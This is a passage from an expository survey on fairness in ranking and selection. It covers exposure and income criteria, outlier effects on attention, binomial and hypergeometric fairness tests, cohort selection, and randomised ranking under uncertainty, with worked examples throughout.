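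The closest replacement for equal opportunity is the *disparate impact* criterion, which requires each group's clicks to be proportional to its relevance. If everyone's relevance is either 0 or 1, $C_G/U_G$ is the average exposure of the relevant people in the group. The criterion then requires relevant people in both groups to get equal exposure, which is equal opportunity with exposure in place of positive marks. With intermediate values, more relevant people get more clicks from the same exposure, so clicks can be proportional to relevance without giving them more exposure. If every individual counted as a group, everyone would need the same exposure. According to the paper, this is unlikely to make sense unless the platform ranks people uniformly at random.

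These criteria can also be impossible to meet because good positions are limited. With three men and three women, no order gives either group more than 1.82 times the exposure of the other. Suppose the men's average relevance is 0.9 and the women's is 0.3. The disparate treatment criterion then requires the men to have three times the women's exposure, which is impossible even if all the men are listed first. A classifier avoids this problem if it can give any number of people a positive label. When a lottery over rankings can meet the criteria, linear programming can find the most useful one.

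### Exposure is not the same as benefit

Patro and colleagues object that exposure is only a stand-in for what people gain from a ranking. In one of their examples, two employers each see a list of three workers. The first, second and third positions receive attention of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first employer's list has a red-group worker followed by two from the blue group, and the second employer's has a blue-group worker followed by two from the red group, so each group's total exposure is 1. But the second employer discriminates against the blue group, skips the worker in first place and treats the other two as first and second. The red group then receives total attention of 1.5 and the blue group 0.4, although the platform divided exposure equally.

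Timing can have a similar effect. If two news agencies take turns in first place but interest in the story halves between the two rankings, the agency that held first place earlier gets more exposure.

*Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by multiplying each item's exposure by the value of a unit of exposure in the current context, such as the time of day. The paper calls the product *income* and requires total income, rather than total exposure, to be proportional to relevance. This could handle the news example if someone can estimate the values.

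Attention can even be harmful. In *Signed Exposure*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) study software agents that contact people on a dating platform. Choosing whom to contact is a selection problem, but it uses exposure in the same way. In a survey of 2,499 users, women were less willing on average than men to hear from such agents. In a model based on the survey, a platform that contacts 10% of users, at equal rates for both sexes, gives women about 1.7 times as many unwanted contacts per person as men. To equalise unwanted contacts, it would have to contact women 0.7 times as often as men. Leshchikova and colleagues prove that a platform generally cannot equalise both attention and the harm it causes.

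### Attention to one item depends on the others

Besides assuming that a position's worth is fixed, position weights may measure attention inaccurately. Income fairness does not solve this second problem, because Li and colleagues still calculate the chance that somebody looks at an item from its position alone.

Patro and colleagues show how links between items can make exposure unequal even when the items are recommended equally often. Suppose a shop recommends five products equally often, so each gets 20% of the attention. Each product's page also suggests two similar products, and a tenth of its visitors move on to each. Two of the products are suggested on four pages each, two on one page each, and one on none. After one round of clicks, their shares are 24%, 24%, 18%, 18% and 16%.

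Eye-tracking studies have found that the attention an item receives depends on the other items in the list. Sarvi, Heuss and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking*, showed 40 students and university staff pages of search results and tracked their gaze with webcams. On an ordinary page of smartphones, attention was highest at the top and decreased down the list. On a similar page, the third phone had a higher price, coloured tags and a longer description, which made it an *outlier*, an item that visibly differs from the rest. People tended to look at it first and longest, and the items at the top received less attention than on the ordinary page. On a page of academic papers, an outlier in fourth place also held attention longest, but it hardly changed the order in which people looked at the items. The study used only one outlier page of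 each kind, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it usually is.

In a larger follow-up, *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search*, Sarvi, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025) showed 118 people lists of 15 products. Some lists had an outlier, a product with an unusual image, price or discount tag, at position 3, 8 or 13. When the product at position 8 had an unusual image, people took 31.8 seconds on average to look at it or its immediate neighbours, and 43.7 seconds to look at more distant products. So an outlier may also bring attention to the items beside it.

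When the outlier was at position 3, people saw it and its neighbours at 25.8 seconds and the distant products at 31.2. This is weaker evidence, because most of the distant products were further down and people would have reached them later anyway. When the outlier was at position 13, most of the distant products were higher up, yet people still saw the outlier and its neighbours slightly sooner, at 34.6 seconds against 37.0. These were shopping pages, and a list of job applicants may have fewer visual differences, but a lone photograph or a famous employer's logo could plausibly have a similar effect.

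One response is OMIT, Sarvi and colleagues' method of searching for a lottery that is useful, meets the disparate treatment criterion under ordinary position weights, and places few outliers in the top positions. In one academic search dataset, where they defined outliers by citation counts, OMIT reduced outlierness in the top ten by about 81% without making the results less relevant, partly because about 90% of the outliers were irrelevant to begin with. If used to rank applicants, the method could itself be unfair, since it would move people down for being unusual, and an unusual applicant may be the best one.

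Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, avoid this difficulty by changing who appears together. They argue that nobody can tell whether a lottery is fair if it includes lists whose exposure can't be estimated. Their method, FELIX, uses the fact that different lotteries can give everyone the same chances of each position. Suppose a page shows two people, with A or B first and C or D second, each half the time. The platform can alternate between AC and BD, or between AD and BC. If D stands out beside A but not beside B, the platform should use AC and BD.

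In experiments, FELIX greatly reduced the number of lists with outliers without lowering usefulness or fairness as measured by position weights. It helps only when suitable combinations of items exist, and the platform must know in advance which combinations distort attention.

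## Testing a ranking against chance when the pool is finite

A list can give two groups different exposure even when the process behind it favours neither. If six of 20 applicants are women and the platform shuffles all 20 at random, the top ten will include exactly three women only 37% of the time. Exposure measures give the size of a gap, but an auditor also needs to know whether luck could explain it. To test this statistically, the auditor chooses a fair random process and flags any list with fewer protected people near the top than that process would usually produce, so the result depends on the process chosen.

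### A coin toss for every position

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, proposed a test that treats each position as an independent draw with a fixed probability $p$ of producing a protected person. The user chooses $p$, which may be the group's share of the pool or a target set by law. Under this *binomial model*, the number of protected people in the top $k$, written $Y_k$, satisfies

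$$\Pr(Y_k \le y)=\sum_{j=0}^{y}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

A prefix fails if this probability, calculated for the observed count, is at or below a chosen significance level, such as 10%. The list fails if any prefix fails.

Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test with searches on XING, a German job platform. The top ten for "economist" was a woman followed by nine men, and the top ten for "copywriter" had one woman, in seventh place. With $p=0.4$ and a significance level of 10%, the test requires at least one woman in the top five and two in the top nine. The copywriter list fails at the fifth position, and the economist list passes there but fails at the ninth.

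FA\*IR can also repair a list that fails the test. It fills positions from the top, taking the best remaining protected person whenever the minimum count requires one and otherwise the best remaining person from either group. In a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, this raised the share of people under 25 in the top 100 from 9% to 15%, with an NDCG of 0.998. Individuals can lose more than such averages suggest. In a ranking of 1,000 criminal defendants chosen from about 18,000, the repair raised the share of African Americans from 25% to 46% with an NDCG of 0.986, but the worst-affected person dropped 319 places.

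### Correcting for many prefixes

Each extra prefix tested gives a fair list another chance to fail. For a list of 12 people with $p=0.5$, the test at the 10% level requires at least one protected person by position 4, two by position 7, three by position 9 and four by position 12. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of coin tosses, 598 miss at least one of these minimums, so the test wrongly rejects 14.6% of fair lists.

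Zehlike and colleagues therefore apply a stricter level to each prefix, chosen so that a fair list has a 10% chance of failing at one or more prefixes. To find this level, they use Yang and Stoyanovich's coin-toss procedure for generating artificial rankings. A biased coin picks the group for each position, and the best remaining member of that group fills it. With $p=0.5$, the corrected level is 3.1% for 40 positions and about 1% for 1,000. If the 40 checks were independent, the level would have to be 0.26%. It can be higher because the checks overlap heavily, since a list with few protected people in its top 20 will probably have few in its top 21.

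For short lists, there may be no significance level that gives exactly the target error rate. In a list of three with $p=0.5$, a test that rejects only when no protected person appears will reject 12.5% of fair lists, and the next milder test rejects none. Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020), in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*, deal with this by calculating the exact failure rate for different tables of minimum counts and searching for the table whose rate is closest to the target.

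With several protected groups, separate tests can set requirements that one list cannot meet. If two groups each have $p=0.3$, both tests require a first member by position 7. If neither group appears in the first six places, the one person in position 7 cannot satisfy both tests. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, replace the coin with a die that has one side per group, but the rolls are still independent.

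### Each choice changes the pool

Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, object to treating each place in a ranking as an independent draw. In their example, three of ten applicants to a conference belong to a protected group, so the first place goes to a protected person with probability 0.3. Once the organisers have admitted one person from each group, two of the remaining eight applicants are protected, and the probability for the third place is 0.25, whereas the binomial model keeps it at 0.3.

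Their alternative draws people without replacement, which is the same as shuffling the whole pool. If the pool has $n$ people, $m$ of them protected, this *hypergeometric model* gives

$$\Pr(Y_k \le y)=\sum_{j=0}^{y}\frac{\binom{m}{j}\binom{n-m}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Each term is the number of ways to choose a top $k$ with exactly $j$ protected people, divided by the number of ways to choose any top $k$.

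FA\*IR assumes a pool much larger than the list, with at least $k$ people of each kind. Under those conditions, treating the draws as independent is a reasonable approximation. But its XING experiment ranked all 40 people in each pool, and only 11 of the 40 economists were women.

The same problem arises in employment discrimination law, where US courts often use binomial calculations to judge whether an employer hired suspiciously few members of a group. Ikuta (2008) argued in *Why Binomial Distributions Do Not Work as Proof of Employment Discrimination* that the assumption of independent trials is unjustified in these cases.

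### One list, two verdicts

Suppose a pool of 20 applicants includes six protected people, and only one of them is in the top ten. A platform that decided in advance to test just the top ten would calculate the probability of one or none:

| Protected people in the top ten | Binomial, $p=0.3$ | Hypergeometric |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| One | 0.121 | 0.065 |
| One or none | 0.149 | 0.070 |

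At the 10% level, only the hypergeometric test flags the list. Counts vary less under the hypergeometric distribution than under the binomial because drawing many people from one group leaves fewer of them to draw later. The hypergeometric variance is the binomial variance multiplied by $(n-k)/(n-1)$, which here is 10/19, or about half.

For a top ten drawn from 1,000 people, the factor is 0.99 and the choice of model hardly matters. If 300 people in that pool are protected, the hypergeometric probability that at most one of them is in the top ten is 0.148. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues say the models start to diverge when the selection reaches about 10% of the pool. They recommend the binomial model when the pool is very large or its size is unknown, as with web search.

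They also state that the hypergeometric model gives a lower probability than the binomial to each individual count at least one below the average. The worked example contradicts this, because the probability of exactly two protected people in the top ten is 0.244 under the hypergeometric model and 0.233 under the binomial. *An exposition of the Uhlmann (1966) inequality* (Dudley, 2007), which explains the German original in English, specifies that the theorem they rely on concerns the probability of a whole tail. In the example, the probability of two or fewer is 0.314 under the hypergeometric model and 0.383 under the binomial. The test also uses tail probabilities, so the error does not affect it.

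### Correcting by shuffling

The hypergeometric test needs its own correction for multiple prefixes. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

1. Shuffle the pool many times, keeping the number of protected people fixed.
2. In each shuffled list, calculate for every prefix the hypergeometric probability of a protected count that low or lower.
3. Record the lowest of these probabilities for each list.
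4. Set the corrected level so that at most 10% of the shuffled lists have a recorded value at or below it.

About 1.5 million shuffles are enough to estimate the distribution of these lowest values to within 0.001, with 90% confidence. The same simulation produces a *fairness score*, the share of shuffled lists whose lowest value is no higher than the real list's. A list fails if its score is below 10%.

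For the pool of 20, one can count the possible orders exactly. Suppose the only protected person in the top ten is fourth, and the platform checks every prefix up to the tenth. The lowest value is 0.070, at position 10, and 9.0% of all possible orders have a value that low or lower, so the list still fails. If that person were eighth, the first seven places would have no protected people, and that share would fall to 4.4%.

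The number of prefixes checked can change whether a list passes. Suppose the other five protected people are 11th, 13th, 15th, 17th and 19th. If the platform checks all 20 prefixes, the lowest value remains 0.070, but 13.6% of orders now have a value at least that low at some prefix, so the list passes. A platform that chose the range after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the list passed.

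Simulation is convenient for larger pools but not strictly necessary. Biologists use a closely related test to check whether a feature is concentrated at the top of a ranked list of DNA sequences. *Discovering Motifs in Ranked Lists of DNA Sequences* gives an exact method that counts the possible orders as paths through a grid.

### Three cohorts of students

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues applied both models to students at an elite university that had recently admitted more low-income students through a government scholarship. They call it an admissions case study, although the lists rank students by grade point average. They tested three cohorts over the full list, with an overall level of 10%:

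| Protected group | Pattern in the list | Hypergeometric score | Binomial verdict |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Students of low socioeconomic status, 58% of the cohort | Under-represented except at the very top | 4.11% | Unfair |
| Students of low socioeconomic status, 32% of the cohort | Close to their share throughout | Above 70% | Fair |
| Women | Over-represented except at the very top | 1.68% | Fair |

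The models give different results only for the third cohort, where roughly the last 30% of the list consists entirely of men. The binomial test does not flag this because its coin-toss process often runs out of one group and then fills every remaining place from the other.

In a smaller pool, the two processes give very different results near the bottom of the ranking. With three protected people among ten, the coin-toss process puts all three in the last three places whenever the first seven tosses all select unprotected people, which happens 8.2% of the time. A random shuffle puts them there 0.8% of the time. The coin-toss process is therefore a poor standard of fairness for a complete list, even though it starts with the right probability.

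The study shows that the choice of model can matter with real data. Nobody knows whether the grades were biased, so the study cannot show which verdict is right.

### From the top of the list to the bottom

The number of protected people in the top $k$ of a finite pool determines the number below it. If one of the six protected people is in the top ten, the other five are in the bottom ten. A random shuffle makes the bottom ten a random sample too, so the probability of five or more protected people there is also 0.070. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues prove that a two-sided hypergeometric test, which detects both too few and too many protected people, always gives the same result for the top $k$ and for everyone below.

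Separate binomial tests of the top and bottom of a ranking can contradict each other. Suppose all six protected people in a ranking of 20 are in the top 13, leaving none in the bottom seven. The binomial probability of six or more in 13 is 0.165, which passes at the 10% level, while the probability of none in seven is 0.082, which fails. The hypergeometric probability is 0.044 for both, because the two outcomes are the same event.

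This guarantee covers only the two parts of a ranking split at a single cut-off. The top ten and bottom ten can both pass while the top five fails. A one-sided test for too few protected people at the top is also equivalent to a test for too many at the bottom, and it would not have flagged the women's cohort.

### Targets other than the pool's own share

An employer may want more protected people near the top than their share of the pool would imply. In the binomial model, it can simply raise $p$. For the hypergeometric model, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues give each protected person a weight of

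$$\omega=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{n-m}{m},$$

where $\rho$ is the target for the first place and everyone else has a weight of 1. With six protected people among 20 and a target of 50%, the weight is 2.33. If the first eight places then go to four people from each group, two protected people and ten others remain, and the chance of a protected person in ninth place is 32%. The binomial model would keep it at 50% until one group ran out.

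*New Approach Fixes Flaw in Fairness Algorithms*, an article from the researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, presents this as a flexible alternative to rigid quotas. However, the method does not hold the list to the target after the first place, so an employer that has promised a shortlist with equal numbers from both groups would still need a quota.

### What a pass or a failure means

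Without weights, the hypergeometric test checks for demographic parity, as does the binomial test when $p$ is the group's share of the pool. Neither accounts for relevance. In the earlier list of three male and three female software engineers, a random order puts all the men first with probability 0.05. The hypergeometric test would flag that list whether the women were almost as relevant as the men or far less relevant. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues explain that FA\*IR assumes group differences in relevance are an artefact of the groups' different circumstances. Where that assumption is wrong, a failed test may reflect a real difference in qualifications. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues leave to future work a version that accounts for scores and could test equal opportunity.

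The hypergeometric test also takes the pool as given. If a job advertisement discourages women from applying, the test cannot detect this, because it compares the ranking only with the people who did apply. FA\*IR can use an outside figure for $p$, such as the share of women in the profession, but a ranking may then fail the test because of the pool and not the ranker.

Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness when the pool is small. If three of ten applicants are protected, a random order leaves all three out of the top four 17% of the time, so even a single uncorrected test at the 10% level would not flag a shortlist of four that excludes them. Participants interviewed for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) said that small candidate pools make fairness harder to achieve. Small pools also make unfairness harder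 to detect, so an employer with many of them would learn more by looking for the same pattern across all of them.

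## Treating similar people similarly when places are limited

Suppose an employer must hire one of three applicants who are identical in every way relevant to the job. The employer's classifier gives each of them a 50% chance of a positive mark, so it satisfies individual fairness, the requirement that similar people have similar chances. The employer considers the applicants in a fixed order, tosses a coin for each, and hires the first to get heads, or the last applicant if neither of the others is hired. The first applicant has a 1/2 chance of being hired. The second is considered only half the time, and so has a 1/4 chance. The third is hired whenever the first two coins come up tails, which also has a probability of 1/4. If the employer shuffles the applicants beforehand, each has a 1/3 chance.

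Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento turned this difficulty into the cohort selection problem in *Fairness Under Composition*. The task is to choose exactly $n$ people from a pool so that, for any two people $u$ and $v$,

$$|\Pr(u \text{ chosen})-\Pr(v \text{ chosen})|\le d(u,v).$$

As before, $d$ measures how different two people are with respect to the job. The probabilities account for all randomness in the procedure, including the order in which the employer considers people.

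### Filling exactly the available places

Dwork and Ilvento give two solutions, both of which reuse an individually fair classifier without changing it. *PermuteThenClassify* has four steps:

1. Put the pool in random order.
2. Run the classifier on each person in turn and accept anyone who gets a positive mark.
3. Stop when all $n$ places are full.
4. If the number of people left ever equals the number of places left, accept all of them.

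This is individually fair because, for any two people, each order of the pool can be paired with the order in which those two have swapped places. Within each pair of orders, the two people's chances differ by no more than they do under the classifier, so the same is true on average across all orders.

*WeightedSampling* gives every possible group of $n$ people a weight, the sum of its members' chances of being accepted by the classifier, and draws one group with probability proportional to its weight. This is individually fair if the classifier would accept at least one person on average from the whole pool. Dwork and Ilvento describe the method as computationally demanding, and 100 applicants can form about 17 trillion groups of ten. Drawing one person with probability proportional to their chance of acceptance, then filling the other places by a plain lottery, gives exactly the same result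 without weighting every group. The classifier therefore affects only one of the $n$ places, which is a weakness of the method.

Filling every place by lottery would also be individually fair, so fairness alone is easy to achieve. In *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, which merges papers from 2020 and 2021, Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2022) look for the most useful fair cohort. They assume the employer knows the scores but not $d$, so they require that no two people's chances of selection differ by more than their scores do.

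They use two measures of usefulness. *Linear utility* is the expected total score of the people chosen. To maximise it, the employer raises or lowers everyone's score by the same amount, keeping each between 0 and 1, until the scores add up to $n$, and uses the results as chances of selection. *Ratio utility* is the smallest ratio of anyone's chance of selection to their score, and is meant for cases where the scores may not reflect what people are worth to the employer. If the scores add up to more than $n$, the best solution is to multiply every score by the same factor.

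The employer still has to turn these chances into exactly $n$ acceptances. A rounding procedure takes two people at a time and randomly moves probability from one to the other, without changing either person's chance on average. At the end, $n$ people have a probability of 1 and everyone else has 0.

The methods give very different results. In the first classification example, the platform gave 44 applicants a score of 0.8 and the other 56 a score of 0.2. If there are ten places, each applicant's chance of getting one is as follows:

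| Method | Score 0.8 | Score 0.2 | Expected total score of the ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain lottery | 10.0% | 10.0% | 4.6 |
| WeightedSampling | 10.7% | 9.5% | 4.8 |
| PermuteThenClassify | 17.3% | 4.3% | 6.6 |
| Best ratio utility | 17.2% | 4.3% | 6.6 |
| Best linear utility | 22.7% | 0% | 8.0 |

Dwork and Ilvento expected WeightedSampling to be the more useful of their two methods, but here it barely improves on a plain lottery. It also does worse than their other method, PermuteThenClassify, in an example from Bairaktari and colleagues, in which an employer chooses two of three candidates with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The expected total score of the two chosen is 1.38 with WeightedSampling, 1.46 with PermuteThenClassify and 1.5 with the best fair method.

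The last row of the table shows how little individual fairness may require. The employer can exclude 56 people completely, because the difference between their chance of zero and the others' chance of 22.7% (0.227) is still less than the gap of 0.6 between the scores.

### When applicants arrive one at a time

Shuffling requires the whole pool, but an employer with rolling applications may have to answer each person immediately. If people arrive in random order and the employer knows how many will come, PermuteThenClassify still works without the shuffle. If the order may favour some people, for example because employees' friends hear about the job first, the employer can randomly choose in advance which places in the queue will be accepted, which is fair but ignores the scores.

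If the employer does not know the size of the pool either, Dwork and Ilvento prove that no solution exists. Suppose there are ten places and ten people have applied so far. They may be the only applicants, so the employer must have accepted all of them to be sure of filling the places. An eleventh applicant would then have no chance, even if they were identical to someone who got in.

Bairaktari and colleagues avoid this result by letting the employer keep some applicants waiting. For ratio utility, their method is exactly fair and optimal, and the number of people waiting is at most a fixed multiple of $n$. For linear utility, two people's chances may differ by up to $\varepsilon$ more than fairness allows. The loss in expected total score is at most $n(\varepsilon+2\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, with about $2n+1/\varepsilon$ people waiting. *Fair and Optimal Cohort Selection for Linear Utilities*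 (Bairaktari, Nguyen and Ullman, 2021) had given a loss of only $\varepsilon$, but the merged paper replaces that bound with this one. With ten places and an error of one percentage point, the employer might keep 120 people waiting and lose up to 2.1 points of total score. This is useful with thousands of applicants but not with 100, because 120 is more than the whole pool.

### Quotas and equal selection

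A quota can make individual fairness impossible even when the employer sees the whole pool. Suppose an employer must fill 20 places, half of them from group A. Group A has ten members and group B has 50, and each member of A has five identical counterparts in B. The employer must take everyone in group A, which leaves ten places for the 50 people in group B. At least one of them has a chance of 1/5 or less, while an identical person in group A is certain to get in, so their chances differ by at least 4/5. Without the quota, a plain lottery would give each of the 60 people a 1/3 chance.

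Dwork and Ilvento generalise the example. If people in one group have close counterparts in the other, the groups' average chances of selection can differ by no more than the average distance between counterparts. When a quota is unavoidable, they suggest running PermuteThenClassify separately in each group, but this treats similar people similarly only within each group.

Khalili and colleagues compared the usual group criteria with their equal selection criterion, which makes each place equally likely to go to a qualified member of either group. They used credit scores for 133,165 white and 18,274 black people, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In their simulation, people apply one at a time until somebody scores above their group's threshold. The thresholds maximise the probability that this person is qualified, which here means not defaulting on a loan.

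When Khalili and colleagues set no time limit and allowed a gap of one percentage point in true positive rates, the best threshold was 99.5 for both groups. The place went to a qualified white applicant 99% of the time and to a qualified black applicant almost never. They then required at least an even chance of filling the place within 100 applications:

| Criterion (allowed gap) | Qualified white applicant selected | Qualified black applicant selected |
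|---|---:|---:|
| Equal opportunity (0.01) | 94.7% | 4.2% |
| Equal opportunity (0.001) | 93.1% | 5.8% |
| Demographic parity (0.01) | 97.6% | 1.3% |
| Demographic parity (0.001) | 87.3% | 11.5% |
| Equal selection (0.001) | 48.3% | 48.3% |

Much of the disparity comes from the gap allowed between selection rates. To have an even chance of filling the place within 100 applications, the employer needs to accept only about 0.7% of applicants. It could accept 0.8% of white applicants and no black applicants and still be within one percentage point of demographic parity. With the tighter limit, black applicants get 11.5% of the places, close to their 12% share of the applicants. So when places are few, an auditor should compare selection rates as a ratio, as the four-fifths rule does, not as a difference.

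Equal selection lowers the probability of choosing a qualified person only slightly, from about 99% to 97%. But it uses thresholds of 98 for white applicants and 65 for black applicants, so it treats people with the same score differently, as a quota does. Two people with the same score are arguably not similar, since qualified black applicants in these data tend to have lower scores than qualified white ones. That may justify some difference in the thresholds, but not equal numbers of places for groups of such different sizes.

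### Fair decisions can combine unfairly

Dwork and Ilvento treat cohort selection as one case of *composition*, in which decisions that are each fair may combine into an unfair system. Another case is competition between decisions, such as when two advertisers bid for a single space on a website. Suppose a job advertiser bids for each of two equally suitable people 50% of the time. A household goods advertiser bids for the first person 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and wins whenever both advertisers bid. The first person then sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the second sees it 40% of the time, although the job advertiser treated them identically.

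One remedy, *RandomizeThenClassify*, chooses an advertiser at random and lets only that one decide whether to show its advertisement. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, both people see the job advertisement 25% of the time. But the website shows fewer advertisements overall.

Repeated applications can also widen a gap. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and each of two colleges admits one with probability 10% and the other with 20%. Each college is individually fair, but the students' chances of getting at least one offer are 19% and 36%, a gap of 17 percentage points. If each college's probabilities were 60% and 70% instead, a second application would narrow the gap from 10 points to 7.

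Group criteria can fail in the same way. Suppose every qualified member of group B has a 75% chance of an offer from each application, while half the qualified members of group A have a 100% chance and the other half have a 50% chance. Equal opportunity holds for one application because both groups average 75%. After two applications, the average chance of at least one offer is 94% in group B and 88% in group A.

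### Close scores and distant positions

A full ranking fills every position, so it raises the problem of cohort selection at every cut-off. If one applicant scores 0.80 and the next scores 0.79, sorting always places the first one higher. If they are the top two applicants, the second gets 37% less exposure than the first under the usual position weights. Whether this is unfair depends partly on how reliable the difference in scores is.

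*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) argues that uncertainty about people's true relevance, or merit, is a primary cause of unfairness. Its starting axiom for two people is that if A is at least as good as B with probability $\rho$, a fair system should treat A at least as well as B with at least that probability. Suppose the evidence gives A a 51% chance of being the better applicant and B a 49% chance. Sorting always puts A first, which gives A an exposure of 1 and B an exposure of 0.63. A fair ranking puts A first 51% of the time and B first 49%, which gives them expected exposures of 0.82 and 0.81.

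For longer lists, a person's chance of a top-$k$ position should match the probability that they are truly among the $k$ best. Singh and colleagues allow a partial version. A lottery over rankings is $\phi$-fair if, for every person $x$ and every $k$,

$$\Pr(x \text{ gets a top-}k\text{ position}) \ge \phi\cdot\Pr(x \text{ is truly among the } k \text{ best}).$$

Setting $\phi=1$ requires full fairness, and $\phi=0$ imposes no requirement. With $\phi=0.5$, the platform in the 51/49 case could put A first up to 75.5% of the time.

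*Thompson sampling* is a simple way to achieve full fairness. The platform draws one possible relevance for each person from the range the evidence supports, then sorts people by the drawn values. To reach an intermediate $\phi$, it can use Thompson sampling with probability $\phi$ and ordinary sorting otherwise. Linear programming can do better by finding the most useful lottery that meets the inequality for every person and every cut-off.

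If relevance is yes or no and the draws are independent, Thompson sampling is closely related to cohort selection. The platform tosses a coin for each applicant, weighted by their score, puts those who pass ahead of those who fail, and orders people randomly within each group. The top $n$ people have the same distribution as a cohort from PermuteThenClassify. Two applicants have different prospects only when one passes and the other fails, so their chances of reaching the top $k$ never differ by more than their scores do. The ranking is therefore individually fair at every cut-off if the scores are individually fair.

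The coin-based rule is also stable. If one applicant's score changes by 0.01, the coin gives a different result at most 1% of the time, so no one's chance of any position changes by more than one percentage point. A rule that always produces the same order from the same scores lacks this stability, because whenever its order changes, at least two people's chance of keeping their position drops from 100% to zero. *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* (Devic, Korolova and colleagues, 2024) studies this property.

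### What the axiom costs

Singh and colleagues consider only who is better, not by how much. Suppose one grant applicant will certainly produce work worth 1 unit, and another has a 1% chance of producing work worth 1,000 units. The second applicant's expected value is ten times as high, but a fully fair funder may choose that person only 1% of the time, because that is the chance that their work will be better. They reply that a funder who values rare breakthroughs should define merit as the chance of a breakthrough. That works here, but the funder must settle the definition before the axiom is useful.

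Another of their examples is harder to accept. An employer knows that one majority applicant has merit 1. Of ten minority applicants, one is very slightly better than that and the other nine have merit 0, but the employer cannot tell which one is better. Full fairness gives each minority applicant a 10% chance and the majority applicant none, so the employer picks someone with merit 0 90% of the time. Singh and colleagues present this as an advantage, because it gives the employer a strong reason to learn more about minority applicants. Until the employer does, a tiny difference in merit leads the rule to exclude someone known to be excellent, which is much like the problem the axiom was meant to solve.

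Groups can lose out when a platform knows less about them. Suppose five applicants in group A each have an estimated 0.9 probability of being suitable and the other five have 0.1, while all ten in group B have 0.5. Each group should contain about five suitable people, but a shortlist of the five applicants with the highest estimates comes entirely from group A. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a ranking criterion for such cases that corresponds, for each group, to a fair lottery among the suitable candidates.

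Experiments suggest that randomising rankings need not make them much worse, at least for films. Singh and colleagues ranked random sets of 40 films from the same genre, using a tenth of the ratings in a public dataset to estimate each film's average rating. Thompson sampling lowered ranking quality, measured by NDCG, by less than one percentage point for comedies, with consistent results for other genres. The largest drop under any setting was 2%.

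They also built a paper recommender for a computer science conference in 2020 and randomly gave users either sorted recommendations (213 active users) or Thompson sampling (248). Thompson sampling roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations on average. With Thompson sampling, users read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, though they bookmarked more. None of these differences were statistically significant, but the study was too small to tell whether fairness reduced engagement. Neither experiment involved hiring, where a bad recommendation does far more harm.

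### What the evidence can support

Thompson sampling requires the probability that each person is among the best, but training data usually record only whether past people succeeded. *Learning from Outcomes* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2019) studies what a ranker can fairly conclude from such records. Suppose half of a population is certain to succeed and the other half is certain to fail, with no feature that distinguishes them. The records look the same as they would if everyone had a 50% chance of success. No method can guarantee each person the right position from these data, so the paper's methods are designed to protect a large collection of overlapping groups.

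One of their examples shows why rankings make this harder. Everyone in group S has a 1/3 chance of success, and the platform correctly gives them a score of 1/3. Outside S, some people are certain to succeed and others are certain to fail, but the platform gives all of them a score of 1/2. Group S then ranks below everyone else, including people who are certain to fail. An auditor who checked only the scores in S would find nothing wrong.

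Dwork and colleagues give two definitions. The first, *domination-compatibility*, requires that whenever a group S dominates a group T, the average success rate in S is at least as high as in T, up to a small error. For groups of equal size, S dominates T if each member of S can be matched with a different member of T who ranks lower. The second, *evidence-consistency*, is stronger and requires a single set of scores that agrees with the ranking and has the correct average for every group in the collection.

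Even an evidence-consistent ranking can place people below others who are less likely to succeed. Suppose everyone in S has an 80% chance of success and everyone else has 50%. A platform could score S correctly and give each person outside S a random score of 0 or 1. The average for every large group would be about right, but S would end up in the middle of the list, below everyone who scored 1. To catch this, an auditor must also check groups that the ranking creates, such as everyone placed above S.

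With these extra groups, the two definitions become equivalent. Dwork and colleagues prove that a ranking meets both if it comes from *multi-calibrated* scores, which are calibrated within every group in the collection. This strengthens the earlier point that guarantees about what scores mean can carry over to rankings. But multi-calibration cannot supply missing information. If a poor school offers no advanced courses, its students cannot show that they would do well in them, and calibrated scores may miss its strongest students.

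### Is a lottery arbitrary?

Many people would object to losing a job on a coin toss. Repetition can even out the luck for products on a shopping site, but an employer fills each job only once. Singh and colleagues accept that a single toss is fair only beforehand, when two equal applicants have the same chance, and not afterwards, when one has the job. They also point out that nobody can verify from one result that the employer chose at random.

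They reply that the alternative is often just as arbitrary. An employer that prefers a grade average of 3.91 to one of 3.90 is in effect breaking a tie at random, but with a rule that is easier to defend. This argument is convincing when the evidence barely separates two people. When the evidence clearly separates them, Thompson sampling rarely puts the weaker one first, so there is less to object to.

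*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) makes a stronger case, based on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. In this theory, a person has a *claim* to something if fairness is a reason to give it to them, because of need, merit or desert. Two patients with equal claims to one kidney should have equal chances of getting it. Broome finds it implausible that a patient whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance at all. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a weighted lottery, which fills each place by drawing from the remaining people with probability proportional to the strength of their claims. If the draws continue until nobody is left, the order in which people are drawn is a Plackett-Luce ranking, a standard kind of random ranking.

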